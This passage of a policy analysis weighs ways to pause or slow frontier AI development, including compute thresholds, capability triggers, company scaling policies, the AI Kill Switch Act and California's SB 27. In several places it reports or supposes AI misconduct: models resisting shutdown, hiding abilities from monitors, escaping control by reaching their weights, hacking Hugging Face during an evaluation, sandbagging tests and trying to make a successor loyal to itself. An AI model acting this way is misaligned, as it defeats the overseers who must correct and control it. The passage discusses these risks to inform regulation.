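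MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, Scher measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across ability levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60×. Results for single levels ran from about 2× to 30,000×. A critic in the comments took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and pointed out that newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests. The critic disagreed with Scher more about the method than about the pace, and expected the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model to fall nearly thirteenfold over the following year.

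Anson Ho, first author on both academic studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He called it "pretty shoddy" and guessed 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. One weakness he admits is that his own statistical model assumes all labs are equally good at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers are up to 61 times more efficient than others.

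A limit's useful life follows from the yearly rate:

years until a tenth of the compute is enough = 1 ÷ log10(yearly fall)

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across 38 benchmarks | About 6× | 1.3 years |
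| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's best guess, all training included | About 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16× to 60× | 7 to 10 months |

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP because it fears what a run of that size could produce today. If training becomes 3× more compute-efficient each year, a developer could get the same result with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the legal limit, in about 2.1 years. At 10× a year, it would take one year. At the prices used earlier, the smaller run would cost $2.5 million instead of $25 million.

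Comparisons between individual models show how much less compute a given capability now takes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used a tenth of the training compute, about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, yet it did better when allowed to reason before answering. Without reasoning, the two were about equal. Mertens and colleagues found that the smallest model from a major developer to reach a low passing mark on MMLU-Pro took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in early 2023 (roughly $300,000 in rented chips) and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP about two years later (roughly $6,000).

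Some comparisons between small and large models exaggerate how poorly compute tracks capability. Hooker notes that Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. A compute threshold would therefore count the smaller model as the larger training run.

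### Would a pause slow this down?

Researchers measured these rates while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, and some of the progress may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both changes bring larger gains in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that is twice as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, a cap that stops runs from growing would also slow the fall in compute needed to reach a given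 capability.

Relying on that would be risky. The study's experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so its estimates for runs of 10^23 are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that abilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A compute cap wouldn't stop developers from improving their data.

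Catching up may also slow because a pause would leave developers with no new leading models to copy. Scher's figures measure how quickly later developers match an ability that someone has already reached, often by learning from the first model's outputs, and during a pause nobody could legally train new models above the limit. Developers below the limit could still catch up with the best models trained before the pause, which would be the ones that had worried governments enough to impose it.

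### Abilities that the training total misses

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. In 2024 fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out barely changed the total. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, but they expected pre-training to remain decisive. They thought post-training would probably not let a model surpass several generations of larger models.

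Reasoning models have weakened that argument. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. OpenAI could use less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' common scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier. Counting post-training compute would still have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, because GPT-5's total was lower. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

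Post-training also lets one developer build on another's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A firm that downloads a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore change its behaviour with less than 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's separate limit on post-training is meant to address this, but it would still allow most such work.

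Inference is a larger gap, because a model can become more capable after training has finished. Its user can let it reason for longer, give it search tools or whole books to consult, or have it try many times and keep the best answer. None of this adds to the training compute total. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, and a program can tell when it has succeeded. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Hooker applies the same 5- to 20-fold estimate to techniques like these.

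The cost of inference limits this somewhat, but not much for serious misuse. Scher cites research in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A company that had to stop training could also move its idle chips to inference and get more out of the models it already had.

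Distillation lets a small model acquire abilities that a large one needed far more compute to learn. The large model, or teacher, answers many questions, and the small one trains on the answers. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A regulator who looked only at the small model's training run could therefore underestimate how dangerous the model is.

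Drafters can close part of this gap by also counting the teacher model's compute, as Aguirre proposes, but developers often don't publish which model was the teacher. Distillation spreads abilities that already exist but is unlikely to produce a model much better than the best available teacher. A pause meant to prevent superintelligence could therefore allow more distillation than one meant to keep existing hacking or biological skills from spreading to people who would misuse them.

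### Hooker's objection, and what could replace a fixed limit

Hooker draws on many of these gaps to argue that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She says the relation between compute and ability changes every year, whereas governments can define low birth weight by a fixed number because babies' weights hardly change from one decade to the next. She also found that neither the EU nor the United States had justified choosing its threshold (10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively) over any other number. Two models with the same total training compute can differ greatly in risk if only one has had safety training.

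Compute thresholds are also hard to set for specialised models. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that amount but did not, in Hooker's view, clearly pose more risk than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the total. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological tools, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on the quality of their data. Even the strictest draft treaty, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, would not prohibit a model that used as much compute as xTrimoPGLM.

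Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for. The EU and US rules used them mainly to decide which models to examine more closely, and both allowed officials to change the thresholds. That is a good defence of those rules but not of the draft treaties, so Hooker's objection is more serious for a pause than for the rules she was writing about.

One answer is to lower the threshold as methods improve. A ban that began at 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years if the compute needed for a given capability fell 3× a year, and to 10^22 if it fell 10× a year. At the faster rate, a ban that began with runs costing $25 million would end up covering runs costing $25,000. Heim and Koessler recognise that better methods are a reason to lower the threshold to keep up with the risk, but also a reason to raise it to spare the growing number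 of small developers who would cross it. Nobody knows the true rate. If an authority assumed 3× and the true rate was 10×, its threshold would be 37 times too high after three years.

A limit on "effective compute" might account for better methods, because this measure multiplies the compute used in training by the gain from those methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against such a limit for now, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure effective compute and can measure it only after training.

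Another option is to set the threshold relative to other models. Heim and Koessler mention tying it to the largest run so far, or to a tenth of it. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, a developer who stays just under the limit can use the equivalent of 15 times as much compute each year. That is acceptable if the aim is to monitor the leading developers, but not if it is to keep every developer below a dangerous level of capability. Under an effective pause the largest run would stop growing, so a relative limit, like a fixed one, would allow more capable models as methods improved.

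Hooker would instead examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several risk measures. This works well for audits because it guarantees regulators models to study every year. It would make little sense as a ban, because it would block some models every year even if all of them were safe, and developers couldn't know their rank until the others had finished training.

MIRI relies instead on restricting research, and argues that compute would then track capability more closely. This is the only one of these answers that tries to keep the compute limit from becoming outdated. The restrictions would also cover much more than a ban on large training runs, because a researcher can test a new idea on a few chips that no inspector monitors. MIRI expects the research rules to become harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research are widely available.

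## Could a pause be triggered by measured capability instead?

A compute limit blocks training runs above a certain size, whether or not the model would be dangerous. A rule could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. That rule would cover developers of any size. If a startup spent $250,000 on rented chips and ended up with a model that could hack as well as an expert, it would cross the capability threshold, even though it had used far less compute than any of the draft treaties would ban for a new model. A large company could carry on training a huge model that was only good at translation. The rule also wouldn't weaken as better training methods reduced the compute needed to reach a dangerous ability.

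In exchange, somebody has to choose the ability and find a way to measure it.

### What could set off the pause

The simplest approach is to name an end point and forbid anyone to build it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people had signed it by July 2026.

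A small firm can be fairly sure that it isn't building superintelligence. The wording is much harder to apply to the leading companies, because the ban covers development and so has to take effect before anyone reaches superintelligence. A training run meant to produce a better coding assistant may look identical to one meant as a step towards superintelligence. Some companies say they are aiming for superintelligence, but they could stop saying so if the law depended on it. This is partly why MIRI's draft treaty relies on compute limits.

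A milestone short of superintelligence would give an earlier signal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, uses one called Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The group's members are confident that the government should slow development aggressively from about that point, but they disagree about whether to start sooner. Their median forecasts for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

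Outsiders can't easily know whether a company would make that choice, and a company could keep its engineers to avoid the restrictions. The AI Futures Project also worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed the milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

A score would be easier to check. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, much like the common scale that Ho and colleagues built. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could use such an index to see whether its other restrictions were working, and tighten them if they weren't. The government could also forbid companies to use any model above a certain score for AI research. The group thinks a fixed ceiling like this would have to be fairly high if the United States were the only country to adopt it.

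A model can have a mediocre overall score and still be dangerously good at one thing, such as hacking. The AI Futures Project suggests an index focused on risky abilities, especially automating AI research.

### A limit of 1% a month

The group's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Several outside organisations would get the same access to each leading company as its employees, and would estimate the chance that the company's work over the coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates, giving each organisation the same weight for every company, and require companies to stay below a limit. The AI Futures Project's example is "less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

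That figure comes from an invented case. Suppose it would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from Automated Coder to an AI that beats the top human experts at virtually everything intellectual. The risk assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if nobody slows down. They think regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Three companies are at the frontier, so between them they have 3 × 18 = 54 company-months in which to use up the 40%. If r is the risk each company adds per month, and the risks are independent:

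(1 − r)^54 = 0.60

r = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%

This rounds to the group's 1%, but the calculation combines the duration at full speed with the risk under regulation. If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months, each company could add only about 0.57% a month without pushing the total above 40%.

The limit also depends on how many companies there are. If ten companies each used the full 0.94% every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 82%. A regulator would have to lower everyone's limit whenever another company reached the frontier, or divide one national allowance among them. So a risk limit that looks the same for every developer would give existing companies a reason to keep new ones out.

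The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% monthly risk of human extinction or disempowerment is enormously high. For comparison, it cites an American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It expects companies would struggle to meet even the 1% limit because AI would be changing so fast.

It still prefers this rule because a company could comply by becoming safer. Suppose engineers caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would help, but they would most need to withdraw the model, which would immediately lower the company's assessed risk. A company could also lower its assessed risk by choosing a less efficient design that people can understand better.

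But the government would be restricting companies on the basis of opinions. Officials could use biased assessments to punish a company they disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove. Companies would also press the assessors to find their models safe. The definition of a takeover is also unsettled. It could mean that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or that a billion people are dead, by which point there may be no government left to intervene. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, already publishes a report on risks at several companies, but without numerical estimates.

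Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, would put the burden of proof on developers. He argues that it should be illegal to proceed with AI that might threaten humanity until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He compares this to the safety cases that governments demand for nuclear power and commercial flight. The 1% rule would instead let a company continue until assessors found too much risk.

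### What the companies promise

Some AI companies set capability triggers for themselves before any legislature proposed one. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If the company's models got ahead of its safeguards, it would have to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote their own frameworks, which Mowshowitz credits to Anthropic's example.

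Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit to doing the latter alone.

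Anthropic still uses capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Another covers the automation of research. Anthropic will consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If compute and methods together normally gave a 9-fold improvement in a year, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

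In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed, for instance because other sources of progress were running out. This makes some sense because the threshold is meant to catch runaway improvement, but it also means that a company could automate most of its research without reaching it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

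Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument. In that case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

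Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that leaves the decision with the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable.

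An example from Carlsmith helps explain why a promise might depend on what others do. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so you have a strong reason to hold back too. A conditional promise can work between competitors who see the danger this way and can check on each other. It doesn't restrain a competitor who thinks the danger is imaginary, whereas a law would.

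Anthropic has since used its freedom to pause. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described this as a precaution, not a response to an incident. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Anthropic had held back the general release of new models because its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough for more capable models.

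Amodei wants legislation to make such decisions less voluntary. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that Congress could empower a federal AI centre to decide when a pause on training is warranted. He prefers pauses tied to missing safeguards over limits on research computing, because a company could end such a pause by building the safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

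### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would act on what an AI system does instead of what it can do. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that the bill was still in committee in late November and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

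The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. At the middle price used earlier, that would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that meet these conditions would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year, considering the burden on small businesses.

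The department could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (its parameters).

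The response must be proportionate. It could range from suspending one user's access to shutting the system down. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

An order to stop training would be unusual under this bill. The actions the bill lists all concern a running system, so a company could probably keep training a successor to the model it had just switched off.

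The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The department might argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out of the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But it would have to win that argument during an emergency, and the unreleased model might still fall outside the definition of a covered system. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill also wouldn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

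### What the tests can miss

A rule based on capability can't prevent anyone from training a dangerous model for the first time, because testers need a model to test. By the time they find a dangerous ability, the company's staff may already be using the model, and a thief could copy it. The test itself can also be dangerous. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI explains that the incident in which models hacked Hugging Face happened during an evaluation that prompted them to attempt advanced attacks to measure their hacking skills.

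A poor result can also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It believed the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. But testers who give a model one try may miss an ability that an attacker would find by letting it try all day. Testers can never be certain that a model lacks an ability, although a single success would show that it has one.

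Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has become harder as models approach the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research that it used at the time. But it wrote that ruling out a crossing with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgement alone. A company can do this voluntarily, but a law that stops development at a threshold needs a definite decision on whether a model has crossed it.

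Models may also come to behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's policy takes into account that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It warns that once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, the assessors may have to treat the evidence as suspect. If training rewarded a model for being cautious in situations that looked like tests, it might learn to be cautious only in those situations, even without human-like motives.

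Developers could also make a model fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies want to score as high as they can on most benchmarks, so regulators can't assume that benchmarks will work as well when a high score would trigger a pause.

### Testing earlier and looking closer

Developers can test a model before it is finished, using copies called checkpoints that they save during training. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements in post-training. If the fourfold rule were applied within one run of 10^26 FLOP, it would require a test at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the prices used earlier, a developer who stopped there would have spent about $60 million of the planned $250 million.

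Testing at checkpoints would catch some models early, but testers would need to do some post-training themselves to see what a half-trained model could become. An ability could also appear suddenly between two checkpoints. Anthropic once planned for this by trying to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. It dropped the fixed figure because its methods couldn't predict confidently how far away the threshold was.

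Fine-tuning, a little extra training on the kind of task being tested, can help reveal a hidden ability. If the model's score jumps after a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. The AI Futures Project proposes doing this with AI research tasks, and having automated auditors search a company's records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. It thinks sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is likely to be detectable this way. That is a reasonable guess, but it is more convincing when a company trained the model to underperform, since that leaves records, than when the model learned to do so by itself.

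Outside evaluators need to work inside the company to see those records. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop. In principle, they can check how the company ran a test as well as the score it reported. This is the best available safeguard against companies gaming the tests, but few organisations can do the work. Anthropic writes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for independently reviewing its risk reports.

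### What a small developer would have to do

All these methods depend on a company having plenty of staff. Anthropic shares each complete risk report with at least 200 employees, more than many startups have. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

Suppose a startup has trained a model with 10^24 FLOP for $2.5 million. The computing for a fine-tuning test might cost about 1% of that, or $25,000, which the startup could probably afford. It would have much more trouble finding biologists who can judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, and getting test questions that aren't public. To test for hacking, it would also need an environment that the model couldn't escape, which OpenAI failed to build.

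If the law required proof of safety before release, the startup would have to stop even though nobody had found anything wrong with its model. A capability rule that seemed to apply equally to everyone would then stop small developers who couldn't afford to prove their models were safe, while large developers would have to stop only if their models were unsafe.

A compute filter could prevent this if the law separated the ban from the duty to test. The ban on dangerous abilities would apply to everyone, but only developers above, say, 10^25 FLOP would have to prove that their models lacked them. The startup would not have to prove anything in advance, but it would have to stop if it or anyone else discovered that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic likewise wants regulators to decide who must submit risk analyses "with an effort to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance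 burden", and it would let one analysis cover a category of models.

The filter would give up some of the advantage of a capability rule, because a dangerous small model might go unnoticed until someone used it. Regulators could reduce that risk by testing a sample of smaller models at public expense, starting with those trained for biology or hacking. They would also have to decide how to treat a startup that fine-tunes a large downloaded model. If the filter counted the compute used to train the original, the startup would face the full set of tests even if it had spent only a few thousand dollars on training. A more proportionate rule would accept the original developer's results and require the startup to test only for dangerous abilities that its own training was likely to improve.

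## What would the 2026 plans to slow frontier developers restrict?

Most of the American plans from the second half of 2026 apply to a company's research as a whole, whereas a compute limit applies to a training run and a capability trigger applies to a model. The plans would limit how much of its computing power a company uses to improve AI, or which models may help with that work, but would still let it train a model of any size.

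The main reason is that AI systems now do some of the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A ban on large training runs does little to stop it, because a company could have thousands of copies of an existing model work on better training methods without starting a run above the limit.

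Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. Pacing seems different to Leicht because a government could choose the speed, but "no one knows what that means" in practice. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would make pacing conditional on thresholds. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company could go as fast as it liked until it crossed a threshold, and would then have incentives to move computing and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications.

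### SB 27's cap on research computing

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead apply its limits from a fixed date, 1 April 2027, whatever AI could do by then. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. Lifland and colleagues, who analysed the bill, support it and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

The limits apply to any "very large frontier developer", which means a company that meets both of these conditions:

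- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the last 12 months, counting both computing and staff pay.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A startup that spends $5 million a year on research would have to spend 200 times as much to meet the spending condition. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but didn't name them.

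A company that meets both conditions could use only a certain percentage of its computing for frontier research. Training, experiments and any AI agents it runs to help with research would count towards the cap. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage.

To see how the cap would work, take a company with the equivalent of a million H100s that uses 64% of them to make its models more capable. That share comes from a sample company in Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for a similar cap. If California chose 15%, the company would have to cut its research computing by about three quarters:

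before the cap: 0.64 × 1,000,000 = 640,000 chips

after the cap: 0.15 × 1,000,000 = 150,000 chips

The company could use the other 490,000 chips to serve customers or do safety work, or leave them idle. It could still train a model of any size, but more slowly. At the middle speed used earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 73 days on 640,000 chips and about 312 days on 150,000.

The company would probably protect its largest run and cut back its experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that share, the company's final runs would occupy 64,000 chips on average. If it kept those runs at full size, it would have 86,000 chips left for all its other research instead of 576,000, a cut of 85%.

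The cap would also allow more research computing as the company bought more chips, because it limits research to a share of the company's computing rather than a fixed amount. With 4.3 million chips, 15% would again be about 640,000. If the company's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found that computing capacity recently had, it would reach 4.3 million in about 18 months. The company would still have far less research computing than without a cap, but more than enough to resume its old pace of experiments. To prevent that, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage. Focal News reports that the California Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the limits every quarter.

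### SB 27's waiting period

The bill would also restrict which models a company may use for research. A frontier model here means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. For a set time after such a model's weights last changed, the company couldn't use it to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the company's AI designs or training processes. The company could still train the model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the length of this period blank too.

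If legislators chose 60 days, a model finished on 1 May could start helping with research on 30 June. If engineers retrained it on 1 June, the new version would have to wait until 31 July, because its weights had changed. A company that updates its models every week would therefore need to keep older, unchanged copies for its researchers. Customers could use each new version straight away.

This reverses the usual order, in which a company's own staff get a model first. The public and the government would have some time to see what a new model could do before it helped build the next one. The delay would also postpone any attempt by a model to sabotage the company's research.

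The wait would not apply to models below 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption one of the bill's two main weaknesses, because a new model below the threshold may already be better than a larger one that is several months old.

### Enforcement and the blank figures

The companies would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and how they divide their computing. The reports would include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Independent checks of these reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the limits begin. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could slow progress in other ways or require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety.

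Only the state's attorney general could enforce the bill, by seeking court orders and fines. It includes no criminal penalties. The maximum fine, per violation per day, would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. The bill also leaves that percentage blank, though it matters more than the fixed sum. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a company of that size could treat $1 million a day as a small added expense for ignoring the cap.

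SB 27 doesn't specify the cap, the wait or the main penalty, so it could be anything from a mild nuisance to a near-pause. Mowshowitz endorses it, though he says he would not have a year ago, when he would have worried more about the state applying it badly or too aggressively. He reports that some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, and that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has doubts about using a share of computing as the measure.

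A companion bill, AB 1, would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend the training, use or release of a particular model, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Officials could use it to stop one dangerous project, whereas SB 27 would slow a company's research in general.

Congress could override both. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would put a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

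### The AI Futures Project's options

SB 27's limits resemble options that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group suggested that the federal government start with the simplest rules and then move to better but more difficult ones.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company keeps to itself. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Companies might prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the pause, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

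Another option would restrict how a company divides its computing. In the group's example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the computing would, so a company with a million chips would have the equivalent of 100,000 devoted to capabilities.

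The safety research has to be public because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. A company that had to publish everything from its safety computing would have little reason to do capabilities work there, since it would be paying for research that also helped its competitors. But it might also keep its latest code and designs out of its safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the minimum once the arrangement was producing good safety research.

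The 70% rule also has a loophole. An outside firm could use a company's models to generate training data and sell the data back to the company, so that research would count as customer service. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

The group's third option is a lag, which would let companies use an AI for AI research only after a set time, such as nine months, had passed since it finished training. According to the group's model of AI progress, the lag would slow progress less than the 70% and 25% minimums at lower levels of capability, and more at higher levels. The group prefers to gain time at the higher levels, where it thinks mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could help more with safety research. In August it recommended that the government choose either the minimums or the lag. It would eventually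 replace whichever was chosen with the monthly risk limit.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) questions whether the extra computing for safety should come from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing among capabilities, safety and customers. Taking computing from capabilities research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new ability, but customers wait longer for better AI and the world spends longer at each level of risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, taking the computing from customers instead, most of it early, cuts that to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better.

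This is a useful warning that slowing research may add little if a company could instead shift more computing from serving customers to safety. But Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every new capability, and the AI Futures Project wants delays that such deadlines might rule out, so the warning doesn't settle whether slowing research is worthwhile.

### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

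Some politicians want a halt rather than a slowdown, including the California legislators who proposed a moratorium in SB 11. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Halting construction would limit how much computing power companies could add, but they could still use their existing chips for any research.

Amodei wants to slow development without a general pause. In November, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

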